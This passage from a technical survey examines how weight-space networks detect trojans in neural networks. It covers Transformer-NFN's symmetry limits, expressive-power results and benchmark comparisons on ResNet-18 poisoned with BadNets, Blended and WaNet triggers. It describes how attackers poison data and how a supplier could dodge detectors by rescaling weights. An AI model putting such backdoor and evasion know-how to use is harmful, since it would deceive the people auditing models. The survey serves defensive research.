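The algorithm has two gaps that matter for trojan detection in attention layers. First, it assigns one permutation to each dimension of an array. If an array has one dimension for heads and another for the coordinates within a head, the layer is equivariant when all heads reorder their coordinates in the same way, but in the real model each head can use its own order. Second, it covers only permutations. In the earlier example, a general-linear change left the head's behavior exactly the same but raised the mean of the query matrix from 0.5 to 2.5, which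 would change a read-out based on that mean.

### Transformer-NFN

Tran, Vo and colleagues designed Transformer-NFN, a weight-space network, to handle the general-linear symmetry. It respects the symmetries of a single block without residual connections, so the coordinates between the attention and feed-forward layers can change order, but not those at the block's input and output.

The construction starts with all the numbers a read-out might use, which are the weights and biases of the block and, for each head, the entries of the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V. The products are necessary because no nonzero linear function of the attention weights alone is invariant. If G multiplies every entry of W_Q by 10, a weighted sum of those entries also grows tenfold, so it can be invariant only if all its coefficients are zero. The same is true of the separate entries of W_K, W_V and W_O.

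The remaining coefficients follow from the permutations. For a stream with D coordinates, each number in the invariant read-out is a constant plus the following terms.

| Quantity | Free coefficients |
|---|---|
| Query-key products, summed over heads | D², one for each entry |
| Value-output products, summed over heads | D, one for each input coordinate |
| First feed-forward matrix | 1 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | D, one for each output coordinate |
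| Hidden biases | 1 |
| Output biases | D |

Tran, Vo and colleagues prove that every invariant read-out built from these quantities has this form. General-linear changes leave both products, and therefore the read-out, unchanged, so a supplier cannot evade detection by multiplying a random matrix into every head.

Equivariant layers come before the read-out. They replace the query matrix W_Q with W_Q Φ, where Φ is a D × D matrix of learned coefficients that all heads share. Because G multiplies W_Q on the left and Φ multiplies it on the right, G(W_Q Φ) = (G W_Q)Φ, which is the equivariance condition. The key and value matrices have their own versions of Φ. The output matrix has two coefficients, one that multiplies each entry and one that multiplies the sum over the output coordinates, because those coordinates can change order. The layers update the first feed-forward matrix by applying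 the four-coefficient rule to its entries and adding terms from the second feed-forward matrix, the biases and the attention products.

The network applies ReLU only to the feed-forward features. Setting the negative entries of W_Q to zero would break equivariance, because the general-linear change mixes the entries. The attention weights therefore go only through linear layers that treat every head alike. After such a layer, each query-key product has the form Φᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K Ψ, where Ψ is the coefficient matrix for the keys. The network then sums these products over all heads.

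By these formulas, Transformer-NFN's output depends on a block's attention weights only through two sums over heads, one of the query-key products and one of the value-output products. It therefore doesn't depend on which query-key product is in the same head as which value-output product. Suppose a stream has one coordinate and a block has two heads, with query-key products 1 and 3 and value-output products 2 and 5. For two tokens with stream values 1 and 2, the attention output at the first token is about 13.22. If the heads exchange their value-output products, the attention output becomes about 12.56, but both sums stay the same, so Transformer-NFN gives both models the same score.

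This is a serious weakness for a trojan detector. The query-key product determines which tokens a head attends to, and the value-output product determines what it does with them, so a head that reacts to a trigger has a particular combination of the two. Training a trojan into a model would probably also change the sums, but the changes in one head would be mixed with those in all the others. The graph that Wolanowsky and colleagues use avoids this problem because two models have the same graph only if they differ by a symmetry.

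Transformer-NFN is also tied to one architecture. Many of its coefficients belong to particular stream coordinates, so a detector trained on models with 768 coordinates has no coefficients for a model with 1,024. Ordinary MLPs process the embedding and the final classifier as flat lists of weights, so the detector is tied to their sizes too. The number of coefficients also rises quickly with the stream width D. At a width of 768, each number in the read-out needs 592,131 coefficients, and one term in the equivariant layer has D³, or about 453 million, for each pair of channels, compared with 124 million parameters in all of GPT-2 small.

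Transformer-NFN isn't invariant to reordering the residual stream's coordinates across the whole model. Coefficients for particular coordinates make sense only if each coordinate plays the same role in every model, which is likely only for models fine-tuned from the same starting point.

### Equal expressive power

A defender might ask whether some of these designs can detect things that others cannot. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) compared the main designs for MLP weights in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, including the layers of Zhou and colleagues, the DWS networks and two graph metanetworks, which turn the input model into a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. Two designs have the same expressive power if they can approximate the same functions to any desired accuracy on any closed and bounded set of weights.

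The paper proves that all of these designs except the neural functional transformer have the same expressive power, by showing that each can approximate the layers of the others. The neural functional transformer replaces the linear layers with a form of attention, and on some sets of weights it can approximate a different collection of functions. This difference disappears if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases, which is almost always true of networks trained in ordinary precision.

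Dayan and colleagues prove that each of the equivalent designs can approximate any continuous property that depends only on the function a network computes. This is the most useful theorem for trojan detection, because a trojan is a property of the function. The proof shows that the designs can simulate running the input model on any chosen input, so two models that no network of this type can distinguish must compute the same function. One suitable score for trojans is the highest average probability that any trigger in a fixed, bounded set gives to the attacker's class. This score varies continuously with the function, so for MLPs a detector that approximates it exists in each of these designs.

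The designs cannot approximate every other function that is invariant to neuron order. Dayan and colleagues construct two weight settings whose second matrices have different ranks but whose graphs a graph metanetwork cannot distinguish. By the theorem above, the two settings must compute the same function, so a trojan detector does not need to tell them apart. This limitation disappears if the biases in each layer are all different, because the metanetwork can then sort the neurons into a standard order by bias.

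Rounding weights to save memory can make biases equal. The paper tested this on 60,000 small networks, each trained to reproduce one handwritten digit. With biases rounded to 16 bits, 98 per cent of the networks still met the condition, but only 73 per cent did at 12 bits and fewer than 1 per cent did at 8 bits. A weight-space network can also order neurons by the size of their incoming weights, and about 80 per cent of the 8-bit networks met at least one such condition. This matters for a detector that relies on traces of training that don't affect behaviour, but not for one that relies only on the function a network computes, unless that detector is a neural functional transformer.

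For transformers, Dayan and colleagues prove a similar result, but only for graph metanetworks. The proof requires that, in each attention layer, the rows of the first head's value matrix have different sums of absolute values, and likewise the rows of the output matrix. Its graphs build in permutation symmetry but not general-linear symmetry. A score invariant to general-linear changes is also invariant to permutations, so such a network could in principle learn to approximate it. But the network would have to learn the general-linear invariance from examples, and the proof covers only a bounded set of weights. A supplier could multiply the weights by matrices large enough to take the model outside any set the detector was trained on. Building general-linear symmetry into the architecture avoids this problem.

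Designs with equal expressive power can still perform differently after training. The same paper reports a test in which a weight-space network must edit a small network that stores a digit so that the strokes become thicker. The mean squared error, in hundredths, was 2.29 for DWS networks, 1.96 for one graph metanetwork and 5.10 for the neural functional transformer. Dayan and colleagues leave ease of training and generalisation to future work. For a defender choosing between the equivalent designs, expressive power therefore matters less than how many reference models they need and how much compute they take to run.

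Editing is also limited because the edited network is the same size as the original and may be too small to compute the desired result. When the graph metanetwork produced eight networks and averaged their outputs, the error fell from 1.96 to 1.06. The size limit probably matters less for removing trojans, since a clean model of the same size can usually do the original task.

### Quasi-equivariant layers

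Strict equivariance is stronger than needed to preserve a network's function. If a supplier changes a model's weights by a symmetry g, an equivariant layer must change its output by exactly g. Tran, Guérand and colleagues point out that any other symmetry g′ would also leave the output network's function unchanged. They call a layer F quasi-equivariant if F(gθ) = g′F(θ) for some g′ in the group, which can depend on both g and the weights θ. They build such a layer by multiplying the output of an equivariant layer β by a group element α(θ) that another part of the network computes from the weights, so F(θ) = α(θ)β(θ).

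For example, in the two-weight model f(x) = abx from the previous section, let β double a, and let α multiply the first weight by 1 + a² and divide the second by the same number.

| Input weights | Input function | After β | 1 + a² | Output weights | Output function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 3x | (2, 3) | 2 | (4, 1.5) | 6x |
| (2, 1.5) | 3x | (4, 1.5) | 5 | (20, 0.3) | 6x |

The second row starts from the first row's weights with a doubled and b halved. Strict equivariance would require its output weights to be (8, 0.75), but (20, 0.3) computes the same function.

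The extra freedom exists only for continuous symmetries such as scaling and general-linear changes. Training normally requires α to vary smoothly with the weights, and no smooth path connects one permutation to another, so α would have to assign the same permutation to every model.

Tran, Guérand and colleagues report that adding their layer to existing designs improved performance considerably on several benchmarks, with slightly more parameters. They also prove that quasi-equivariant layers followed by an invariant read-out give the strict invariance required for a clean-or-trojaned verdict. But α then has no effect on the verdict, because F(θ) and β(θ) differ only by a symmetry, and a read-out invariant to the whole group gives the same result for both. In the example, such a read-out can depend only on the product of the two weights, which is 6 for any α. The same argument applies to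 several quasi-equivariant layers in a row.

Any gain in detection would therefore have to come from departing from this scheme. For instance, the read-out might be invariant to only part of the group, but the detector's output would then no longer be guaranteed to stay the same under the group's other transformations. Quasi-equivariance is more promising for a network that edits weights to remove a trojan, because many different sets of weights give the same repaired model.

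## Experiments on transformers without trojans

A weight-space network with the right symmetries helps a defender only if it learns more from a given set of reference models than simpler methods do. Most of the evidence on whether this holds for transformers comes from models without trojans. Three research groups built populations of clean transformers and trained weight-space networks to predict a property of each model, such as its accuracy or the mix of text in its training data. The table lists the populations. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, so one training run can supply several.

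| Population | Size | Parameters per model | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and news classifiers, Tran, Vo and colleagues | 62,756 and 63,796 checkpoints | About 20,000 for digits | Training settings |
| Language models trained on mixed text, Wolanowsky and colleagues | 3,000 models | 91,000 to 150,000 | Text mixture, blocks, heads |
| Language models, half of them fine-tuned, Wolanowsky and colleagues | 4,000 models | 3.8 to 5.1 million | Heads, feed-forward width, training settings |
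| Vision transformers of one size, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 3,640 checkpoints from 728 runs | 21.7 million | Pre-trained starting point, training settings |
| Vision transformers of mixed sizes, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues | 5,075 checkpoints from 1,015 runs | 2.0 to 85.9 million | Architecture, starting point, training settings |

### The layer-statistics baseline

StatNN, which Unterthiner and colleagues introduced in 2020, represents each model as one row of summary statistics from all its layers and fits an ordinary predictor to the rows. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the incoming weights (2, −1, 1, 3) have mean 1.25 and variance 2.19, and the outgoing weights (5, −2) have mean 1.5 and variance 12.25. If the chosen statistics are mean and variance, the network's row is (1.25, 2.19, 1.5, 12.25).

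As with sorting, reordering the neurons doesn't change the row, but the row doesn't record which weights belong to the same neuron. General-linear changes can still alter the row.

An equivariant network may beat a flattened-weight classifier only because of permutation symmetry, which StatNN also provides with very little compute. Beating StatNN is better evidence that the network uses relations between individual neurons. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues treat StatNN, which summarises each layer before any information passes between layers, as one extreme of a family of designs. At the other extreme, a plain graph metanetwork does all its processing at the level of single neurons. Their own hierarchical network is in between. It applies one of its layers to the graph of neurons, pools each attention head or layer into a single node, and does the remaining processing on the much smaller resulting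 graph.

### Predicting accuracy

Tran, Vo and colleagues built their population to test Transformer-NFN, their network with built-in general-linear symmetry. Each input model has an embedding, two blocks with two heads each and no residual connections, and a classifier. Half of the models classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other half classify AG News articles by topic. The models share an encoder architecture but vary in optimiser, learning rate, regularisation, initialisation and dropout.

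The task is to predict each model's test accuracy from its weights, scored by Kendall's τ, the rank correlation used earlier for convolutional networks. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.9 means that the predictor puts 5 per cent of pairs of models in the wrong order. The baselines include an MLP, StatNN, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Because most of the models are quite accurate, the paper also gives results for subsets above several accuracy thresholds.

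| Predictor | MNIST, all models | MNIST, above 80% accuracy | AG News, all models | AG News, above 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-NFN | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| MLP | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| StatNN | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| XGBoost | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.872 |

Two other tree methods, LightGBM and random forest, scored below XGBoost in all four columns.

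Transformer-NFN slightly outperforms the baselines in every comparison. On the full AG News set, it misorders about 4.5 per cent of pairs, compared with about 6 per cent for the MLP. Conditions were unusually good for methods that ignore symmetry, because the models are tiny and share one encoder, and there are more than 60,000 of them per task, far more than the whole TrojAI programme produced. On MNIST models above 80 per cent accuracy, the lead over the best baseline shrinks to 0.004. This subset is the most relevant to trojan detection, because a competent attacker makes a model as accurate as a clean one.

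Much of the information about accuracy seems to be present in several parts of a model. When Tran, Vo and colleagues gave Transformer-NFN only parts of each MNIST model, they obtained a τ of 0.902 from the transformer blocks, 0.847 from the final classifier and 0.424 from the embedding, compared with 0.905 from the whole model. On AG News, the blocks alone gave 0.909 and the whole model 0.910.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison on a quarter of the MNIST checkpoints and added graph networks. They then moved to much larger models. To make the population of vision transformers with 21.7 million parameters each, they fine-tuned five pre-trained models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, varying the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They put all checkpoints from a run in the same data split, so no predictor was tested on a later checkpoint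 of a run it had seen in training.

The mixed-size population starts from eight pre-trained vision transformers of about 86 million parameters each. To create a smaller model, the researchers kept the first few blocks and, within them, the stream coordinates, heads and feed-forward neurons with the largest weights, then fine-tuned the result on CIFAR-100. They trained the predictors on models of up to 48 million parameters and tested them on unseen architectures in the same size range. The table also reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average accuracy. For the hierarchical network, it gives the range across the versions tested.

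| Predictor | Small MNIST models, τ | 21.7 million parameters, τ | 21.7 million parameters, R² | Mixed sizes, τ | Mixed sizes, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.554 |
| Transformer-NFN | 0.906 | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| Plain graph network | 0.916 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.577 | 0.491 |
| Hierarchical graph network | 0.916–0.919 | 0.862–0.940 | 0.872–0.979 | 0.849–0.863 | 0.941–0.962 |

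On the small models, the plain graph network, which respects only permutations, did slightly better than Transformer-NFN, which also respects general-linear changes. General-linear symmetry was therefore not necessary for a good result, but it may still help, since the two networks differ in many other ways.

On the large models the order changes, and StatNN beats the plain graph network by 0.073 on the fixed-size population and by 0.218 on the mixed one, although the graph network has access to every weight. One probable cause is that the plain network could have only one layer on the 21.7-million-parameter models, because a second did not fit in one processor's memory. With one layer, a neuron's features depend only on the neurons directly connected to it. The plain network's poor result may therefore reflect its limited depth more than the value of neuron-level information.

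The hierarchical network can be deeper because most of its layers work on the pooled graph. It scores highest on both large populations, though not in every version. Two versions that differ only in the type of their first layer scored 0.862 and 0.940 on the fixed-size population. The lower score is below StatNN's, and the two versions differ by about as much as StatNN and the plain graph network do. The paper does not report the spread over repeated runs for these figures, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to chance in training.

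The same ordering holds for predicting how well the 21.7-million-parameter models perform on corrupted images. The researchers measured each model's average error over 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, relative to a reference model. StatNN reached a τ of 0.899, the plain graph network 0.873 and the hierarchical versions 0.914 to 0.938.

The comparison on large vision transformers does not include a flattened-weight classifier. It would have been an interesting baseline, because every model in the fixed-size population started from one of five pre-trained models and probably keeps much of that model's neuron order.

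### Predicting the training text

Wolanowsky and colleagues chose tasks closer to the questions an auditor might ask about a downloaded language model. For the first, they trained 3,000 small models to predict the next character of text drawn from Shakespeare, TinyStories (simple children's stories) and Wikipedia. Each model had its own random mixture of the three, such as 80, 15 and 5 per cent, and all received the same amount of text. The task is to recover the three proportions from a model's weights.

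They scored the predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted proportions equal the true ones and grows as they diverge. If the true mixture is 80, 15 and 5 per cent, a prediction of 70, 20 and 10 scores about 0.03 and a prediction of one third each scores about 0.49. The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true proportions.

Their graph network, GMT, comes in two versions. GMT-P puts each attention weight on its own edge and respects only permutations. GMT-GL puts the products of query and key matrices, and of value and output matrices, on the edges, so it also respects general-linear changes. The baselines are an earlier graph design by Lim et al. and Kofinas et al., an MLP on the flattened weights, and DeepSets, which treats all the weights of a model as one unordered collection. The first row of the table, calculated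 here for comparison, gives the expected scores of a predictor that always answers one third each, if the researchers drew the mixtures uniformly.

| Predictor | KL divergence | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always one third each | 0.265 | 0.198 |
| DeepSets | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Flattened MLP | 0.264 | 0.195 |
| Flattened MLP with augmentation | 0.272 | 0.199 |
| Earlier graph design | 0.170 | 0.144 |
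| GMT-P | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| GMT-GL | 0.124 | 0.119 |

The flattened MLP and DeepSets scored almost the same as a constant guess. The graph networks learned the task, and both versions of GMT had a KL divergence about 27 per cent lower than the earlier graph design. Even so, GMT's predicted proportions are off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the constant guess.

GMT-P and GMT-GL are indistinguishable here. Their KL divergences differ by 0.0002, while the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.006 for GMT-P and 0.014 for GMT-GL. Building general-linear symmetry into the graph brought no measurable gain, even though the models all started from different random weights, so their heads should differ by arbitrary general-linear changes as well as by order.

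The earlier graph design leaves out the token embedding, which might explain why it did worse. To test this, Wolanowsky and colleagues removed the embedding and unembedding from all the inputs. Every graph network got worse, so these matrices carry information about the training text. GMT still stayed ahead at every training set size. Without the unembedding, the earlier design no longer improved with more training models. GMT might do better if its graph identified which of the 64 shared characters each row of the embedding belongs to.

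Transformer-NFN can only process models with a single architecture, so the researchers compared it with GMT on 500 models that share one. Transformer-NFN's KL divergence was 0.294, which is worse than the expected score of the constant guess, while both versions of GMT scored 0.204. In contrast, Transformer-NFN succeeded at predicting accuracy. One difference is that it had more than 100 times as many models in those experiments. Another is that the language models here have residual connections, and Transformer-NFN isn't invariant to reordering the residual stream.

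### Detecting fine-tuning

Among experiments on clean transformers, the second population of Wolanowsky and colleagues most closely resembles a trojan detection problem. They trained 4,000 language models with six blocks on Shakespeare, then fine-tuned a random half on Wikipedia with LoRA. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. Here the product had rank 4, so it could change a matrix with 320 columns along only four directions. Each of a fine-tuned model's 24 main weight matrices had a 50% chance of receiving an update. The researchers then merged the updates into the weights, so the fine-tuned models had the same form as the others. Each base model appears only once, either before or after fine-tuning, so a detector cannot compare the two versions.

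The first task is to detect whether a model was fine-tuned, and the second is to identify which weights changed in the fine-tuned models. The table gives AUROC for both tasks, accuracy for the first, and macro-F1 for the second. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which fall when the classifier misses members of a class or wrongly assigns others to it.

| Classifier | Whole model, AUROC | Whole model, accuracy | Each weight, AUROC | Each weight, macro-F1 |
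|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSets | 0.578 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.431 |
| Flattened MLP | 0.624 | 0.500 | 0.561 | 0.431 |
| Flattened MLP with augmentation | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.780 | 0.526 |
| Earlier graph design | 0.936 | 0.837 | 0.974 | 0.904 |
| GMT-P | 0.950 | 0.848 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| GMT-GL | 0.956 | 0.861 | not applicable | not applicable |

The flattened classifiers failed again. Their accuracy of exactly 0.5 and macro-F1 of 0.333 mean that they gave every model the same label. On the second task, the flattened MLP's scores match those of a classifier that labels every weight as unchanged.

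The graph networks separate the classes well, and most of the benefit comes from using a graph at all. For whole models, the earlier graph design's AUROC is 0.31 higher than the flattened MLP's. Moving from that design to GMT-P adds about 0.014, and general-linear symmetry adds another 0.006. These last two gains are small and could partly be noise, since the paper doesn't repeat the fine-tuning experiments with different seeds. GMT-GL might have improved with more training, because its large graphs limited it to at most 130 passes through the data, compared with 400 for the others.

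The gain from the better graph is clearer on the second task, where GMT-P mislabels 4.8 per cent of the weights and the earlier graph design mislabels 9.6 per cent. GMT-GL cannot do this task because its attention edges hold products of matrices instead of individual weights.

The classifier marks individual weights, but a LoRA update changes practically every entry of the matrix it is applied to, so all weights in a matrix have the same label. The classifier therefore effectively makes 24 yes-or-no decisions about each model. For a trojan confined to a few neurons, it would have to distinguish between weights in the same matrix, which this experiment does not test.

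### Training on transformed copies

Augmentation is the usual way to teach a symmetry to a classifier that doesn't have it built in. The classifier trains on transformed copies of each model with the same label. In their digit experiment, for example, Zhou and colleagues used copies with reordered neurons. Wolanowsky and colleagues went further and transformed every model in every pass through the training data with a random member of their whole symmetry group, which includes general-linear changes to the heads. They did not transform the test models.

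Augmentation made two of the flattened MLP's three results slightly worse. The KL divergence on the text mixtures rose from 0.264 to 0.272, and the AUROC for detecting fine-tuned models fell from 0.624 to 0.589. The AUROC for marking the changed weights improved from 0.561 to 0.780, but the augmented MLP was still far behind the graph networks.

One reason is that a three-block, one-head model from the text-mixture population has more than 10^445 orderings of its neurons, stream coordinates and characters. The MLP trains on at most 400 versions of each model, one per pass through the data. It doesn't need to cover every ordering, but it would have to infer a very large symmetry from a tiny sample.

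The general-linear part of the augmentation may itself hurt the classifier. No uniform distribution over all invertible matrices exists, so the experimenter has to choose how strongly to distort the heads. If the distorted heads do not resemble those that training produces, the classifier learns from models unlike those it is tested on.

The flattened MLP also had handicaps unrelated to symmetry. Its input was a vector padded with zeros to the length of the largest model, so the same position could hold different kinds of weight in models with different numbers of blocks. In the text-mixture experiment, its first layer alone had about 613 million weights, trained on fewer than 3,000 models, whereas the graph networks had between 240,000 and 350,000 parameters in total. A classifier that first selects a small number of informative weights, as Huster and colleagues did for trojans, or that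 sorts the weights within each layer, would be a stronger baseline. The experiments show that the graph networks can learn something this MLP cannot, but not how they would compare with a good flattened-weight classifier.

### From clean models to trojans

Predicting accuracy well is weak evidence that a network can detect trojans, because attackers try to leave accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also reflects the entire training process, and Tran, Vo and colleagues found signs of it in almost every part of the model. A trojan may leave a much fainter trace. Transformer-NFN ranks small models by accuracy very well even though it ignores how query-key and value-output products are paired within heads, so a network can evidently do well on this task while missing something that matters for a trojan.

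Text-mixture prediction is more relevant to trojan detection, since an attacker who poisons the training data also changes the mixture. But an average error of 12 percentage points is far too large for detecting poisoned examples that make up 5 per cent of the data. Poisoned examples do share a consistent purpose, so training a network specifically to recognise them may be easier than training one to estimate the proportions of three ordinary kinds of text.

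Fine-tuning detection is the closest proxy for trojan detection because attackers can plant trojans by fine-tuning, including through adaptors. Wolanowsky and colleagues show that a graph network can recognise the effects of a rank-4 update without access to the original model, which is encouraging for a defender who has only the finished weights. However, moving from Shakespeare to Wikipedia changes the model's behaviour on almost every input, while a trojan is meant to change it only when the trigger appears.

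A larger problem is that the clean models in this experiment were never fine-tuned. Many harmless models in public repositories are fine-tuned, and a detector that reacts to fine-tuning would flag them all. The score of 0.956 doesn't show whether this detector can separate harmless from malicious fine-tuning, which a trojan detector has to do.

It is also uncertain how much of that score requires a graph. Wolanowsky and colleagues did not run StatNN or any other layer-statistics baseline, and StatNN beat the plain graph network on the 21.7-million-parameter vision transformers, 0.877 to 0.804. A low-rank update adds to the existing weights, so it probably increases the spread of values in the matrices it changes. Per-layer statistics might detect this, particularly since about half of the matrices in a fine-tuned model stay the same and provide a comparison. DeepSets' failure is some evidence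 against this explanation, since it could also have learned statistics of the weights. But DeepSets pools the weights of all layers, which would make a change to only some of them harder to detect.

A more informative experiment would fine-tune every model in a population on the same text with the same method, and add trigger examples for only half of them. One could then compare StatNN, a graph network and a classifier on sorted weights on the same models. The input should include the embeddings. Wolanowsky and colleagues left them out of the fine-tuning experiments because LoRA had not changed them, but an attacker who uses a rare token as the trigger might leave the clearest trace in that token's embedding.

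## Experiments on trojaned models

In the most direct test of symmetry-respecting detectors, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained graph networks to find trojans in convolutional image classifiers (ResNet-18, about 11.2 million parameters each). Their best design separated trojaned models from clean ones almost perfectly. A plain graph network with the same permutation symmetry did no better than guessing on two of the three attacks.

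Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on transformers. Researchers have looked for trojans in transformer weights in other ways, including with a language model that takes the weights as input tokens and with a hand-written score for vision transformers.

### Three attacks on ResNet-18

The clean population consists of 1,600 models that learned from random starting weights to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Their learning rates and weight decay vary widely. For each attack, the researchers trained another 200 models on poisoned data. They added a trigger to between 5 and 50 per cent of the training images and relabelled those images as one randomly chosen target class. The three attacks differ in the trigger:

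- BadNets puts an opaque white patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of the image.
- Blended puts the same patch there at 20 per cent strength, so the picture shows through.
- WaNet warps the whole image smoothly, too slightly for a person to notice.

Each trojaned model has a clean twin with the same random seed, learning rate and other settings, and the two differ only in their training images. The clean models are split into 1,120 for training, 240 for validation and 240 for testing, and each trojaned model goes into the same split as its twin. A detector therefore cannot score well by recognising settings from its training set.

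The researchers balanced the training split by discarding clean models at random, but left the other two splits unchanged. On Blended, the plain graph network labelled every test model as trojaned and was right 9.2 per cent of the time, so about 9 per cent of the test models contain a trojan, or roughly 24 against 240 clean ones. A detector that labelled every model clean would be about 91 per cent accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

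The table gives the AUROC for each attack and for a harder four-class task in which the detector must also identify the attack. Figures are averages over three training runs, except those for the plain network with GRIT layers, which come from a single run. GRIT is an attention-based graph layer more expressive than ordinary message passing, in which each node combines information from the nodes directly connected to it.

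| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN (layer statistics) | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Plain graph network | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.959 |
| Plain graph network, GRIT layers | 0.978 | 0.430 | 0.578 | 0.968 |
| Hierarchical network, message passing | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Hierarchical network, GRIT layers | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

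StatNN's AUROC is within 0.014 of the best network's on every attack, but its detection rate can be much lower. On BadNets, StatNN caught 77.5 per cent of the trojaned models at its chosen threshold, while the hierarchical network with GRIT layers caught 99.2 per cent. StatNN's accuracy of 0.971 implies that it also flagged about 0.9 per cent of the clean models. In a repository where one model in a thousand contains a trojan, StatNN would raise about 12 false alarms for every trojan it caught.

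The best network made almost no mistakes, but the test is too small to show how well it would work in such a repository. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on 240 clean models could have an actual false-alarm rate of just over 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### Why symmetry was not enough

All five detectors in the table output the same prediction when a model's neurons are reordered, so permutation symmetry cannot explain the differences between them. The experiment also doesn't measure how much this symmetry helps detection, because it doesn't include a flattened-weight classifier. Such a classifier would probably do badly on models that started from random weights, as the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues did on raw weight vectors.

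Dayan and colleagues' theorem on the expressive power of graph metanetworks doesn't cover ResNet-18. Even if it did, it would show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training on a few hundred models finds them.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that the traces of a trojan depend on relations between distant layers. This is plausible, since a trojaned network has to detect the trigger near its input and connect the result to one class at its output. In the graph of a ResNet-18, the two most distant neurons are 18 steps apart. The plain graph network passes information one step per layer, and the researchers tried designs with two to four layers. Pooling shrinks the hierarchical network's graph from 10,125 nodes to 43, which makes more processing across layers practical.

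The GRIT results are consistent with this account. GRIT layers made little difference on the graph of neurons. On the pooled graph, the researchers combined GRIT with features that describe random walks between nodes, which let each node draw on a wider part of the graph in one step. This version raised the AUROC from 0.896 to 1.000 on BadNets and from 0.970 to 1.000 on WaNet. Part of the gain may come from steadier training, since the message-passing version's AUROC on BadNets had a standard deviation of 0.122 over the three runs.

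Another experiment in the paper shows that reach matters for a different task, predicting the accuracy of small MNIST transformers. The rank correlation between a plain graph network's predictions and true accuracy rose from 0.856 with two layers to 0.916 with eight, which is about the same as the hierarchical network's.

StatNN complicates the explanation because it passes no messages. But its predictor takes the statistics of all layers as input, so it can compare distant layers directly. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues attribute its good results to the scarcity of training data, since simple features are less likely to overfit small datasets.

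The results on the four-class task support the idea that the plain network had trouble learning from so few models. The same network that failed on Blended and WaNet separately had an average recall (the share of a class identified correctly) of 0.783 over the four classes. To reach that figure, it must have identified at least 57 per cent of the Blended and WaNet models on average, even if it identified every clean and BadNets model. It could therefore detect the traces of at least one of these attacks. The four-class task has three times as many trojaned models to learn from, and the extra labels may also have helped. On WaNet alone, the network's recall averaged 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.388, so its verdicts varied greatly between training runs.

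It is also unclear whether a good trojan detector needs to process individual neurons. To predict the accuracy of clean ResNet-18 models, the researchers tried a hierarchical network that pools each layer without first processing the neuron graph. It scored 0.898, against 0.893 for the version with a neuron-level layer. They did not repeat this on the trojaned models. If the result carried over, the advantage would come from comparing summaries of layers, and the detailed relations between neurons that equivariant layers preserve would matter little.

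### What the detectors may have recognised

The poisoned data differs from the clean data in class balance as well as in the trigger. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. When a share p of the images, drawn evenly from all classes, moves to the target class, that class ends up with p + (1 − p)/10 of the training set, which is 14.5 per cent at the lowest poisoning rate and 55 per cent at the highest. A detector could learn to recognise models trained on imbalanced data, perhaps from the weights of the final layer, without learning anything about triggers. The twin design doesn't rule this out, because the clean twin has balanced data. A useful control would be a set of models trained on equally imbalanced data without a trigger.

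The poisoning rates are also high, averaging 27.5 per cent. An attacker who poisons 1 per cent of the data might leave a much fainter trace. The description of the population gives neither the trojaned models' accuracy on ordinary images nor their attack success rates, so readers cannot check how well the models meet the attacker's two conditions.

StatNN had the most trouble with BadNets, the attack with the most visible trigger. It caught 77.5 per cent of BadNets models, compared with 89.4 per cent of WaNet models and 97.8 per cent of Blended models. The visibility of a trigger in an image is therefore a poor guide to how easily a detector can find the attack in the weights. An opaque patch is easy for a network to detect, so the network may need only small changes to respond to it, while a faint or distributed trigger may require changes to many weights.

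Each of the three separate detectors was tested on the attack it was trained on, and the four-class detector was trained on all three attacks. The experiment doesn't test how a detector trained on BadNets and Blended performs on WaNet, which a defender who doesn't know the attacker's method needs to know.

### The missing experiment on transformers

There appear to be no published results from training a symmetry-respecting weight-space network on trojaned transformers. Transformer-NFN and the graph networks of Wolanowsky and colleagues have been tested only on clean transformers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues applied their hierarchical network to trojans only in ResNet-18, but their graph for transformers gives each attention head its own nodes, so the same detector could in principle take a trojaned vision transformer as input.

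The ResNet-18 result may not carry over to transformers. Attention heads have a general-linear symmetry that convolutional networks lack, and the hierarchical network accounts only for permutations. The ResNet-18 models were also all trained from random weights, whereas people usually build a transformer by fine-tuning a public one.

An experiment on clean vision transformers shows why the choice of pre-trained model matters. The researchers trained accuracy predictors on models fine-tuned from four pre-trained models, then tested them on models fine-tuned from a fifth. On new models fine-tuned from the first four, the rank correlation was 0.855 for StatNN, 0.821 for the plain graph network and 0.885 for the hierarchical one. On models fine-tuned from the fifth, it fell to 0.003, 0.109 and 0.203. The test was severe because the fifth was one of only two pre-trained models that other researchers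 had trained from scratch for an earlier collection. If trojan detection behaves the same way, a defender would need reference models fine-tuned from the same public model as the suspect one.

### A language model that reads weights

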